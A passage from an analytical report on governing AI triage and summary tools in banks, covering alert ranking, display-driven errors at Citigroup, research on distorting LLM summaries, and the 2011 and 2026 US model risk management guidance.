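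Evidence on automatic closure seems scarcer. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* relies on public and simulated data. In a simulation, the true status of every alert is known, so a tester can count the suspicious alerts that the model dismissed. A bank would have to estimate that number by sampling dismissed alerts.

### The comparison with the old process

Supporters of ranking can reply that unranked queues miss cases too. If the team in the earlier example reviewed 4,000 of its 100,000 alerts in order of arrival, it would find about 40 of the 1,000 suspicious cases and miss about 960. With the ranking it misses 200, so a bank that abandoned the ranking because of those misses would miss many more.

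This reply makes the right comparison, although few banks choose alerts purely by order of arrival. Most already have rules or experienced staff that put some alerts first. A fair test would compare how many cases the system and the old process find among the same alerts with the same number of reviews. At OCBC, reviewing 302 alerts at the old yield would have found about 184 confirmed mules. About 55 of the 140 extra mules could therefore have come from reviewing more alerts, and the other 85 from the better yield.

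The total can change little even when many of the cases do. When Hong and colleagues reordered the list that had 89 suspicious accounts in its first 100, one version of the second model brought 31 suspicious accounts into the first 100 and pushed out 36, on average. A bank can study such changes with little work, because cases on both lists don't affect the comparison. If the old and new lists each contain 4,000 alerts and share 3,000, the bank needs to compare only the 1,000 unique to each list, or a sample of them. It may find that the new ranking detects more mules but misses a kind of trade fraud that the old rules caught.

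A ranking may also miss the same kind of case every time, while a queue in order of arrival gives every kind some chance of review. This makes the ranking's mistakes more predictable, and criminals can exploit them. Launderers already split up large cash transactions to stay below the US reporting threshold of $10,000. The man who deposited huge sums at TD had tried several banks and considered TD's policies by far the most permissive. Reviewing a few low-ranked alerts at random makes a ranking's mistakes harder to exploit.

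A bank whose system does better than the old process may still have too few investigators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency repeatedly warned U.S. Bank against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. In the example with 100,000 alerts, the ranking works much better than reviewing alerts in order of arrival, but the bank could still find most of the 200 missed cases by hiring enough people to review the next 6,000 alerts.

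## Whether presentation changes decisions

The investigator closed the furniture importer's alert without opening the two tabs that gave reason for suspicion. If the bank had arranged the screen differently, the investigator might have made a different decision from the same data and score.

Presentation can affect decisions through order and prominence, warnings, and summaries. Order and prominence influence what a reviewer reads first, or reads at all when time is short. Warnings fail when the software hides them or staff click past them. Summaries can leave out a fact or change how a reviewer interprets it. A bank that changes all three at once can't tell which change affected decisions.

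Two expensive mistakes at Citigroup show how approval can fail when a display misleads the people approving. Neither system was AI.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's order. The order screen accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. At about $7,684 a unit, this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in UK financial markets.

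The trader did check the total, but in a field that was wrong. A price feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1. The field showed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). (The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.) The hard blocks applied to orders for a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares, and stopped $248 billion of the sale. The rest were soft blocks, for example on single-stock orders above $50 million. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click, without scrolling down. The soft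 warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list, and it gave no amount because of the missing price.

Hidden warnings are only part of the explanation, because a second pop-up showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader still clicked OK. The trader may have been used to clicking through pop-ups, or may have been reassured by the figure on the earlier screen.

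Later controls stopped most of the orders, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest after 14 minutes. It lost $48 million. The trader noticed the mistake in a separate risk system, which showed a fast-growing bet on falling prices where the trader expected the opposite. Two monitoring teams had failed to raise the alarm in time, and one team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders.

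The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000. Both criticised the pop-up but said the main missing control was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. A clearer warning might have helped, but software can block an order more than 7,600 times the intended size.

### Three approvals of the Revlon payment

In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that the bank's loan software, Flexcube, could handle the transaction only if staff entered it as a full repayment of the loan. They then had to redirect the principal to an internal account to keep it in the bank.

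Staff entered the internal account in a field labelled "principal" on the Flexcube payment screen. *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan* (Lowenstein) reproduces the screen, where the principal appears to be staying inside the bank. But Flexcube also required the internal account in two other fields, "front" and "fund", which staff had not changed, so about $900 million went to the lenders.

One person entered the payment details, another checked them, and a senior manager gave final approval. The trial court found that all three believed filling in the "principal" field was enough to send the principal to an internal account, although the bank's manual named two other fields as well. The first person therefore filled in the screen wrongly, the checker thought it looked correct, and the manager approved the payment because the principal appeared to be going to the internal account. A final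 warning showed that money would leave the bank, but not how much. It looked normal because the interest was supposed to leave.

If three reviewers each miss an error 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it once in 1,000 cases. But if they all misunderstand the screen in the same way, the second and third approvals add almost no protection. A fourth approver at Citibank would probably have helped only if they had seen different information, such as the total amount about to leave the bank.

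The trial judge ruled in 2021 that the lenders could keep about $500 million they had not returned. An appeals court set that ruling aside, and Citibank had settled with all ten lenders by December 2022, according to Law360's case page *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

### What comes first

An earlier Citigroup incident shows that the order of alerts can matter. In May 2018, the firm had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff saw the alert for the purchase and resubmitted part of it, but did not see the alert for the sale until the closing auction was over. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

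The PRA found that the monitoring system did not rank alerts by value or urgency, so staff worked through them in sequence. Ranking the alerts might not have been enough, because the system also failed to link the two orders and the trader had not told the monitoring staff about them.

The order of a source document can also affect what a language model includes in its summary. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that models favoured earlier text in about 10 per cent of cases. They split each source into three parts, compared the summary with each, and counted it as biased if it was clearly more similar to the beginning than to the middle. This is a rough measure, since writers often put the most important points first. Favouring earlier text is more worrying when the source is a company's accounts, where a note near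 the end may contain the auditor's doubts.

### Summaries that change the tone

Alessa and colleagues also used an AI classifier to label each source and its summary as positive, neutral or negative. The two labels differed in 26 per cent of cases. The texts were news interviews and product reviews, and most of the models were small or old, such as GPT-3.5-turbo, so current models may do better.

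The researchers then tested whether such changes affect readers by asking 70 people to read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, against 52 per cent for readers of the originals, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* The difference is 32 percentage points, not "32% more likely" as the university describes it.

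The researchers chose examples with extreme changes of tone, such as from negative to positive, so the experiment measures the effect of badly distorted summaries rather than typical ones. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), the most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy.

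In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen found that AI summaries of hotel reviews were too favourable on average, especially for poor hotels and those with few reviews. Holtz objected in *Information Disclosure and AI*, a discussion of the paper, that one dataset and one summarisation model cannot support a claim about AI systems in general. A lender should still check for the same pattern, because an overly favourable summary does more harm when the borrower is weak.

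### Summaries of company reports

In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models shorten 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 earnings call transcripts, all from large US companies, to about 4 per cent of their length. Two other models then read either the original or the summary and judged whether it supported a bearish, neutral or bullish view of the company.

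| What the judging models read | Judgement changed, filings | Judgement changed, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The original again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary written with instructions to keep context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better of two such summaries, after a check against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The top row shows how often the judging models changed their judgement when they reread the same text. Ordinary summaries changed the judgement more than four times as often. Even summaries with 40 bullet points still changed it much more often than rereading did.

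The summaries were mostly plausible and could be factually correct, but they tended to lose context, such as caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts. For example, a filing might explain that higher profits came from a one-off property sale, while the summary mentions only the higher profits. Context made up 25 per cent of the facts in the filings but only 9 per cent of those in the summaries.

Lee and colleagues tested whether this loss mattered by adding the missing context back to summaries that had changed the judgement. This restored the original judgement for 37 per cent of the filings. Adding the same number of random or boilerplate facts restored it for 16 to 19 per cent, so the extra length does not explain the whole effect. The gap was smaller for earnings calls.

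Summaries of the same document by different models also led to different judgements about a quarter of the time. Two analysts at one firm could therefore disagree about a company only because they use different summarising models.

The main limitation is that the readers were also models. A human analyst might notice that a summary looks suspiciously positive, or might already know about the property sale. The results show that summaries often omit information that can change a judgement, but not how often bank staff would change theirs.

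Summaries also affect decisions inside AI systems that keep notes as they work through long documents. In *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a company disclosure moved an AI model's decision score by 0.191 on average across 12 firms. When the researchers removed the disclosure's influence only from the model's running summary, the effect fell by 0.124, or about two-thirds, even though the model still processed the disclosure itself. A log showing that an assistant processed a document is therefore weak evidence that the document affected its advice.

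### When a summary helps

Supporters of summaries can reply that it is unfair to judge a summary against the original. A credit officer with half an hour cannot read 200 pages of accounts, and may overlook the same caveat that the summary leaves out. A good summary removes boilerplate and gives the officer more time for the parts that matter.

There is some evidence that presentation changes decisions. Lee and colleagues tried their summaries in a commercial product that forecasts share returns. They measured the correlation between its ranking of companies and the actual returns in the next quarter. Compared with using the original documents, the correlation was 8.3 per cent higher with summaries checked against the source and, on the paper's figures, about 13 per cent lower with ordinary summaries.

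So a summary that changes a judgement may sometimes improve it. But the evidence covers one product over three quarters, the forecaster was software, and the paper gives only relative changes in the correlation. The result supports using carefully checked summaries and is evidence against assuming that any fluent summary will help.

### Comparing displays at random

A bank can test a display by showing reviewers the same kinds of case on one of two versions of the screen, chosen at random. It should compare missed cases and needless escalations between the versions, because staff may prefer a screen that makes them faster but less careful. The bank should change the order and the summary one at a time to separate their effects. A version with no summary would show whether the summary helps.

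Such a test needs a fair number of cases. If reviewers miss a share p₁ of suspicious cases with the old screen and p₂ with the new one, the number of suspicious cases needed for each screen is roughly

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the share of suspicious cases missed from 30 to 20 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the bank needs about 290 suspicious cases per screen, or 580 in total. Few banks could wait for that many new cases with known answers, but 20 reviewers could each assess 29 old ones, mixed with harmless alerts.

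The calculation treats the reviews as independent, so the bank needs more reviews if a few investigators do most of them. Investigators who use both screens may also bring habits from one to the other. For example, someone who learns from the new screen to check the date of the customer file may start doing so on the old one, which would hide part of the new screen's benefit. Giving each investigator only one screen avoids this but requires more people.

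### Checking summaries and opening sources

A bank can check a summary for omissions by listing the facts in the source that could change the decision and counting how many are missing from the summary. The importer's summary would fail this check because it omits the age of the customer file and the new foreign supplier. The list should cover caveats at least as thoroughly as headline figures, since summaries tend to omit them.

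AI can do part of this work. In Lee and colleagues' method, an AI agent compares two summaries, searches the source wherever they disagree, and picks the one with better support. The agent may only choose between the summaries, because letting it rewrite the text tended to damage the context. In the forecasting product, the original document stays in use if the agent cannot resolve a discrepancy. Staff still need to check a sample against the full source, because both summaries may omit the same fact, leaving no disagreement for the agent to investigate.

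Reviewers also need easy access to the source. The triage assistant could link each statement to the payment or document behind it, and show the date of the customer file next to the description of the business. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) offers tentative evidence that reading more reduces the effect of wording. Students chose between a safe option and a gamble, with the outcomes worded as lives saved or lives lost, and could open cards for more information. The wording made a 19-point difference to how often they chose the safe option when they opened at most one card, but no clear difference when they opened more.

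But the students chose how many cards to open, and careful people may be less sensitive to wording anyway. Each topic also appeared with only one wording, so differences between topics could have affected the result. A bank can record how often reviewers open the sources, but if it makes them do so before closing a case, they might just click through without reading.

### Changes to screens and prompts

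A prompt is the set of instructions a language model receives. Changing the prompt can alter decisions even if the model and data stay the same, as the instruction to keep context did in Lee and colleagues' tests.

Smaller changes, such as rewording a probability, can also affect advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested language models on 6,644 problems, presenting the same probabilities as gains or as losses. The advice changed between "yes", "uncertain" and "no" in 32 per cent of the problems, although reversals from yes to no were uncommon. A developer who replaces "a 92 per cent chance of repayment" with "an 8 per cent chance of default" in a prompt may therefore make a lending assistant more cautious without meaning to.

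A bank should treat a change to the prompt or screen as a change to the decision process if it could affect what reviewers decide. Before release, it can run a fixed set of old cases through the old and new versions, compare the outputs, and have reviewers decide some of the cases where the outputs differ. It should also keep the old prompt and screen, so that it can restore them and later reconstruct what a reviewer saw. Moving the summary above the payments, hiding a warning or preselecting "close case" needs a trial, but correcting a spelling mistake on a menu does not.

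The tests should cover the whole path from data to decision. Citigroup tested its trading systems one at a time, so it did not test how an order passed through all of them. A full test of the triage assistant would include a missing data feed, to check that the screen marks the value as missing instead of showing a plausible number.

Temporary changes need particular care. In March 2020, when markets were volatile, Citigroup raised the price movement needed to suspend an order from 5 to 15 per cent. Nobody reviewed the new level until after the error in May 2022, when the firm put it back to 5 per cent. Traders had also made 985 changes to another limit without the required approval. If a bank shortens its alert summaries to get through a backlog, it should set a date for the old version to return unless somebody approves an extension.

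## The case for model risk management as owner

Somebody at the bank has to run the tests that would show whether the triage assistant does harm, such as sampling alerts below the cut-off, planting wrong advice and comparing two versions of a screen. A control owner is the named person or function accountable for a control's design, its operation and the evidence that it works. Model risk management is an obvious candidate for this role because it already does similar work on the bank's other models, and its guidance has long covered the decisions people make with a model's output.

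In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued that guidance in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with a shorter, looser text. Bankers often call the two versions SR 11-7 and SR 26-2, after the Federal Reserve letters that introduced them.

### Inventory, validators and the authority to object

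Under the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a bank should keep a firm-wide inventory that records each model's purpose, its actual or expected use, any restrictions on that use and the names of the people responsible. Validators should test a model before its first use, and the bank should review it at least once a year. Validators should have explicit authority to challenge developers and users, and risk-control staff should be able to restrict a model's use.

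The aim is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It requires incentives, competence and influence. The manager of a triage team may have little incentive to look for problems. In the example with 100,000 alerts, halving the team raised the yield but doubled the missed cases, so a manager whose bonus depends on the yield would be rewarded for it. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, and may wrongly think a model is safe because its results look good for the bank.

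The 2011 guidance also covers how a model's results are reported. It divides a model into an input component that takes in data and assumptions, a processing component that turns them into estimates, and a reporting component that turns the estimates into useful business information. Under the guidance, validators should examine all three and check that reports are complete and indicate the model's limitations. The investigator's screen is arguably the triage assistant's reporting component. It shows a score of 58 without explaining that the vendor built the score only to set the order of work, so a validator would have good grounds to object.

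Banks should also analyse why officers override a model and whether the overrides turn out to be right. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, are often a sign that the model needs revision. At both of the banks compared earlier, which had the same 2 per cent override rate, overrides reduced errors, so this test would raise doubts about both models. The analysis is useful, but it would not reveal the 850 mistakes that officers at the second bank accepted.

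As control owner, model risk management would decide which tests the assistant needs, check the results and restrict its use if necessary. It would not own the assistant. Under the 2011 guidance, a model's owner is ultimately accountable for its use and performance, and business units are generally responsible for the model risk their strategies create. Validators generally have no part in developing or using what they test. The triage team would still be responsible for the alerts it closes.

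### What changed in April 2026

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that applies theory to turn data into estimates | Only complex methods of this kind; simple arithmetic and fixed rules without such theory are out |
| How much oversight a model needs | Depends partly on materiality, with no method for assessing it | Depends on materiality, which combines exposure and purpose |
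| Effective challenge | Detailed advice on incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and standing, in less detail |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Overrides | Banks analyse reasons and results | No mention |
| Vendor products | Banks validate their own use and plan for the loss of the vendor | Banks validate and monitor the product; no explicit call for a contingency plan |
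| Size of bank | No threshold, though the FDIC added one of $1 billion in 2017 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Status | Guidance with frequent references to supervisory expectations | Non-compliance brings no supervisory criticism by itself |

The new treatment of materiality helps the case for model risk management. In the Federal Reserve's text, exposure is how much a model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, which a bank can measure, for example, by the size of the portfolio affected. Models whose purpose is to help a bank meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier. A high rating on either exposure or purpose can justify more rigorous oversight. The triage assistant's ranking therefore probably qualifies by its purpose alone, because it helps the bank meet its duty to report suspicious activity.

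For a triage tool, a better measure of exposure than portfolio size would be the number of cases that nobody reviews because of how the tool ranked them. Portfolio size is a poor measure because a missed alert may involve little of the bank's own money.

Other changes weaken the case. The 2026 text omits the reporting component and override analysis, the parts of the old guidance most relevant to an investigator's work. The agencies also now consider the rigour of a validation more important than the structure of the risk-management function. A bank could therefore place its validators outside that function and still follow the guidance.

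The rules on vendors matter to a bank that licenses its AI assistant from an outside supplier. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were supposed to get evidence from the vendor of how it had designed and tested the product, and to check the product against their own outcomes. The revised guidance still calls for validation and monitoring but accepts that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. It also no longer mentions contingency plans. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that banks heavily dependent on outside models think carefully before relying on that omission.

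The $30 billion threshold appears to match the OCC's cutoff for community banks, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. The guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models or unusual activities, but a US bank with $20 billion in assets, conventional business and one rented triage assistant would probably fall outside it.

The change in status may matter most inside the bank. Examiners long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A validator could therefore tell a reluctant manager that the bank's supervisor would object. That threat is weaker under the new text, although the agencies can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management. Validators now depend more on the authority the bank's own policies give them.

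### The triage assistant under both versions

The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on how the 2011 guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems. It had let each bank decide whether its system was a model, but gave two examples that were not: simple stand-alone tools that flag transactions on a single factor, and systems that add up cash transactions at branches for compulsory reports. The new exclusion of fixed rules is similar but more general. With no separate text on anti-money-laundering models, banks now have to apply the general definition to each part of a system like the triage assistant.

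| Part of the process | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that raise alerts | Sometimes a model | Outside, if the rules are fixed and have no statistical or economic basis |
| Statistical ranking | A model | A model |
| Cut-off that results from staffing | Part of how the bank uses the ranking | Part of how the bank uses the ranking |
| Screen that shows the score | Arguably the reporting component | No specific provision |
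| Generated summary | Unclear, because the output is text | Outside, as generative AI |

The classifications in the table are interpretations, because neither text discusses an assistant of this kind. The 2011 definition required a quantitative output, and a summary is not quantitative. A footnote added that qualitative approaches outside the definition should still go through a rigorous control process.

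Excluding fixed rules is a weakness, because some of the worst failures happen before any ranking. Personal customers could hardly ever trigger TD Bank's rules for Zelle payments, which appear to be fixed rules. The payments that TD's software never screened involved no model. A team that followed the 2026 definition closely could validate the ranking thoroughly and never check which payments could raise an alert.

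### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because they consider it "novel and rapidly evolving". The summary still needs controls, but a footnote in the Federal Reserve's text leaves the choice of controls, and of who runs them, to the bank's wider governance.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, said the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". By early December the request did not seem to have appeared, but Reuters had reported in June that supervisors were already asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for what it now calls Super Intelligence. Some principles of model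 risk management "may be instructive" under that framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, accepts that the old guidance suited language models badly but objects to removing it without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests generative AI and who provides effective challenge. It also notes that the old regime named an owner and an independent validator for each model. A bank that drops generative tools from its inventory may have no owner or validator to name.

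Supporters of model risk management can argue that although the guidance limits what supervisors address, the bank is free to give its validators a wider remit. Testing the score and the summary separately also makes little sense, because the investigator reads them together. Suppose the vendor changes the summary to describe a score of 58 as "typical for a retailer". A validator responsible only for the ranking would find no change, although investigators might now find the score reassuring.

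### Testing how staff use the output

A bank that wants its validators to cover the summary needs a way to test text, which has no single right answer. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, building on the 2011 guidance that the agencies have since replaced. They worked at Wells Fargo, but the paper gives their own views.

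Their method starts with a risk rating, which sets the minimum amount of testing and monitoring. The rating depends on how heavily the business relies on the output, how much harm an error would do, how complex the model is and how feasible the necessary controls are. The same language model would therefore get a different rating for drafting internal announcements than for summarising alerts. If a bank's only safeguard is for investigators to check the summary against the payments, and they have no time to do so, the control is not feasible and the rating should go up.

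The method covers eleven areas of testing, including data quality, prompt choice, fairness, and false statements in the output. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that generated text may describe a trend correctly but get the details badly wrong, especially where it involves financial figures. They also want developers to check that outputs are complete, which could catch omissions like those in the furniture importer's summary.

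Staff may also use a general-purpose model for something the bank never approved. An investigator might ask the assistant whether to close an alert when the bank has tested only its summaries. Validators could look for such questions in the logs, and the bank could then block them or test the assistant for that use too.

These tests still examine what the system produces. To validate its use, the bank would also have to test what people do with the output. In the example with 20 deserving cases, a smaller and more hurried team filed a third fewer reports from the same ranking. A validator who tested only the ranking would give it the same grade whichever team used it.

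Such a validation could begin with the inventory. For the triage assistant, the entry would list the decision the output supports, who sees that output, the prompt and screen versions, and how many alerts the team can review. Before launch, investigators would decide a set of old cases with and without the assistant, and validators would compare the results. After launch, the validators would monitor missed cases below the cut-off and the results of reviewer tests like those described earlier.

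Both versions of the guidance offer some support for this. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to validate "their own use of vendor products", and to run a revised model alongside the old one and compare both with real outcomes before switching. Under the 2026 text, the comparison with real outcomes takes account of the model's business use. A bank may also use a model before validation is complete, for instance to meet an urgent business need, if it sets suitable controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

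The authority to restrict a model is particularly useful when advice helps in most cases but harms one group, like the recent arrivals in the earlier credit example. Validators who found this could tell the lender to stop showing the recommendation on those applicants' files until the vendor improved it. Officers would then decide those files unaided and still use the advice on the others.

### The objection that validators test models

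Critics reply that this describes a function most banks do not have. Validators are usually specialists in statistics and programming, and they test the model they are given. None of the eleven areas in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' method measures whether a reader catches a bad summary. The paper calls for periodic tests of the controls on a model's use, but it classes technology and third-party risks as "non-model" risks. One paper cannot establish what banks generally do, but this one comes from people in the field who were trying to extend validation, and most of their tests still go no further than the model's output.

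Part of this objection concerns skills, which a bank can hire or teach. Measuring how often investigators accept wrong advice requires sampling, a comparison group and an estimate of the margin of error, all of which validators know well. They know less about investigating money laundering, and would need experienced investigators to establish the right answers for old cases. The 2011 guidance already called for validators to be familiar with the business that uses a model.

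Independence is a harder problem, because validators who redesign the screen after finding a fault in it will later test their own work. The bank can avoid this by having the triage team and the vendor design the screen while the validators approve the test and check the results. The Federal Reserve and OCC accepted a similar division in 2011, when they allowed developers and users to do some validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically and did further checks.

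Cost also limits what validators can take on. A bank could reasonably prioritize systems by materiality, reserving tests with reviewers for those that affect a legal duty or settle many cases without a person seeing them. It would only list and monitor the rest.

The most serious difficulty is that restricting a model does not help when the fault lies elsewhere. In the example with 100,000 alerts, the bank misses 200 cases. If validators responded by suspending the ranking, the bank would miss many more. More investigators would help, but model risk management does not control the triage team's budget.

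Validators can still approve the ranking on a condition, for example that the team reviews at least 4,000 alerts a year. A manager who wanted to halve the team would then need a new approval, and the validators would report how many more suspicious cases the bank would miss. Whether this stops the cut depends on how much influence the validators have. The 2011 guidance was in force when U.S. Bank ended its testing below the cut-off, despite strong evidence that its caps on alerts were too strict.

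## The case for sharing control among existing functions

Validators can object to a misleading summary, but other functions already negotiate the vendor's contract, approve software releases and decide what the bank must report by law. People who favour shared control want each function to control the part of an AI system it knows, instead of training one department to do everything.

Supporters of shared control start from the fact that the triage assistant is a model, software and a purchased service at once, and a fault in any of these can change what an investigator decides. The trade group CBA (2025), which represents US consumer banks, told the White House that the existing guidance on models and third parties should apply to AI at both banks and non-banks. It also complained that supervisors apply that guidance inconsistently.

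### Hsu's three approaches

Michael Hsu's essay for the Systemic Risk Centre sets out the argument most fully, although he has doubts about it. Hsu is concerned with category errors, in which risk managers put something new in an existing category because it seems similar enough. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, investors and regulators treated everything with a AAA credit rating as low-risk, whether it was ordinary corporate debt or repackaged mortgages.

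According to Hsu, a bank that treats generative AI only as a model ignores the risks it carries as software and as a purchased service. But putting it through the processes for all three may still not be enough if none of them addresses what is new about the technology. People can ask a language model for almost anything in ordinary words, its workings are hard to interpret, and it produces outputs that nobody programmed. Hsu thinks standard validation techniques do not work on such models and that banks need purpose-built tests.

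He expects banks to take one of three approaches. The first is to "shoehorn" AI into existing processes, perhaps with an oversight committee to connect them. Under this approach, validators would test the triage assistant's score, technology staff would approve its release and the third-party team would check its vendor, with each group following its normal procedure.

The second approach starts with how the AI is used and adapts whichever processes overlap there. An AI coding platform involves the software and third-party processes but not model risk management. A document-search system that the bank builds around a language model may involve the model and software processes but not the third-party one. The triage assistant needs all three, so the bank would ask what each must contribute to a sound decision about an alert.

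The third approach is a separate framework for AI that borrows from all three processes. The bank would not have to put a language model through tests designed for credit scores, but it would have to decide which tools the new framework covers. For example, the assistant's ranking may come from an ordinary statistical model, which could move to the new framework along with the summary or stay in the old one.

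Hsu wants banks to look at outcomes and revisit their choice of approach often, and he does not recommend one approach for every bank. He lists practices at leading institutions, such as running a second AI model in parallel to compare answers. The essay has no results showing which approach works best, and it covers AI that acts, such as an agent trading shares, more than AI that influences people's decisions.

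### What technology risk controls

Technology risk staff check whether a system works as designed, securely and without interruption. Their evidence includes test results, records of changes, access logs and recovery exercises. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires much of this from banks, insurers and investment firms. Firms must have procedures for recording, testing, assessing, approving and verifying all changes to their information and communication technology (ICT) systems, and most must test their continuity plans at least once a year.

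The technology function can usually stop a system faster than any other function. It can refuse a release, restore the previous version or disconnect the software. DORA requires firms to design their networks so that they can cut connections instantly. Technology staff are also well placed to find faults like the one at Citigroup, where a missing price feed put a false total on the trader's screen.

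Tests are more likely to miss software that works as designed but still misleads people. If the design puts the assistant's summary above the list of payments, a test will confirm that the summary is there. DORA's definition of an incident has a similar limit, because it covers unplanned events that compromise the security of a firm's systems and harm its data or services. An investigator who closes the wrong alert after reading a true but misleading summary has not caused such an incident, so DORA's review after major incidents does not apply.

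A bank must already plan for a day when the assistant is unavailable. It could also use its yearly continuity test to measure the assistant's influence, as well as the bank's ability to cope with an outage. During the test, some investigators would assess old alerts without the assistant, and colleagues would assess the same alerts with it.

### What third-party risk controls

The third-party team asks whether the bank can rely on a supplier and could manage without it. The main US guidance, which Hsu signed as acting comptroller (Federal Register, 2023), covers planning, checks before signing (due diligence), contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. The team collects evidence such as the supplier's accounts, independent audit reports, security tests and outage plans, and checks how much the supplier depends on subcontractors. The bank remains as responsible for work done by a supplier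 as for work it does itself.

DORA has the same principle. According to Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), which reproduces the article, firms must also manage ICT supplier risk as an integral part of ICT risk. An EU bank therefore has less freedom to let its technology and third-party teams work separately.

The third-party team has the most power before the bank signs, when it can refuse the supplier or insist on better terms. Afterwards, it depends on the rights in the contract, such as to audit the supplier, demand repairs or leave. Leaving can be slow because, if the assistant ranks every alert, the bank needs another way to prioritise alerts before it can end the contract.

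A small bank may have little bargaining power. The 2023 guidance suggests that such a bank consider using another supplier, doing the work in-house or negotiating jointly with other banks. Regulators have also acknowledged that core providers, which run banks' basic account systems, sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*.

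Most of this evidence is about the supplier, but influence arises when the bank's own staff use the product. An auditor can confirm that a vendor protects data and tests its code without reviewing any of the alerts that staff closed. A badly chosen performance target can make the influence worse. If the contract rewards the vendor for the number of alerts the team clears per hour, the vendor has a reason to make alerts easy to close. The agencies warned in the Federal Register against targets that encourage volume or speed without regard for accuracy.

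The guidance also mentions regularly testing the bank's own controls over supplier risk. Where human review is the main safeguard on a rented system, a bank could reasonably plant errors as part of that testing. The third-party team would need help from validators and experienced investigators, because its usual documents would not show whether anyone had caught the errors.

US regulators plan to replace the 2023 guidance on third-party risk management. Under their September 2026 proposal, banks would no longer identify "critical activities" that need closer oversight, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). They would instead focus on relationships whose disruption could lead to a non-trivial breach of law or has a material likelihood of causing material financial harm. The proposal also drops the detailed lists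 of points to consider in contracts and monitoring. The agencies have extended the comment period to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

The triage assistant would probably still count as higher-risk, because an outage could stop the bank from reporting suspicious activity. But a definition based on disruption draws attention to outages, and the importer's alert went wrong while the service was running normally.

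### What compliance controls

Compliance staff ask whether the bank meets its legal duties and can justify its decisions. They may sample closed alerts, read the reasons investigators recorded, check that reports went out on time and follow up complaints. At a lender, they can compare the reasons in refusal notices with the factors that actually went into the score and the loan officer's decision.

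The power of these functions to stop a system depends on the bank's own rules. A business manager should find it hard to dismiss an objection that a system would break the law, but can still prevail because of seniority or budgets. Staff at TD Bank, for example, repeatedly pointed out gaps in monitoring but could not get them closed.

Compliance reviews work best where there is a record to check. Investigators record a reason for every alert they close, but no one records why an alert was never opened. Complaints are a poor substitute because customers seldom know what the loan officer's screen showed, and complaints won't reveal money laundering that the bank missed. Where the investigators work in compliance, compliance is also checking its own work.

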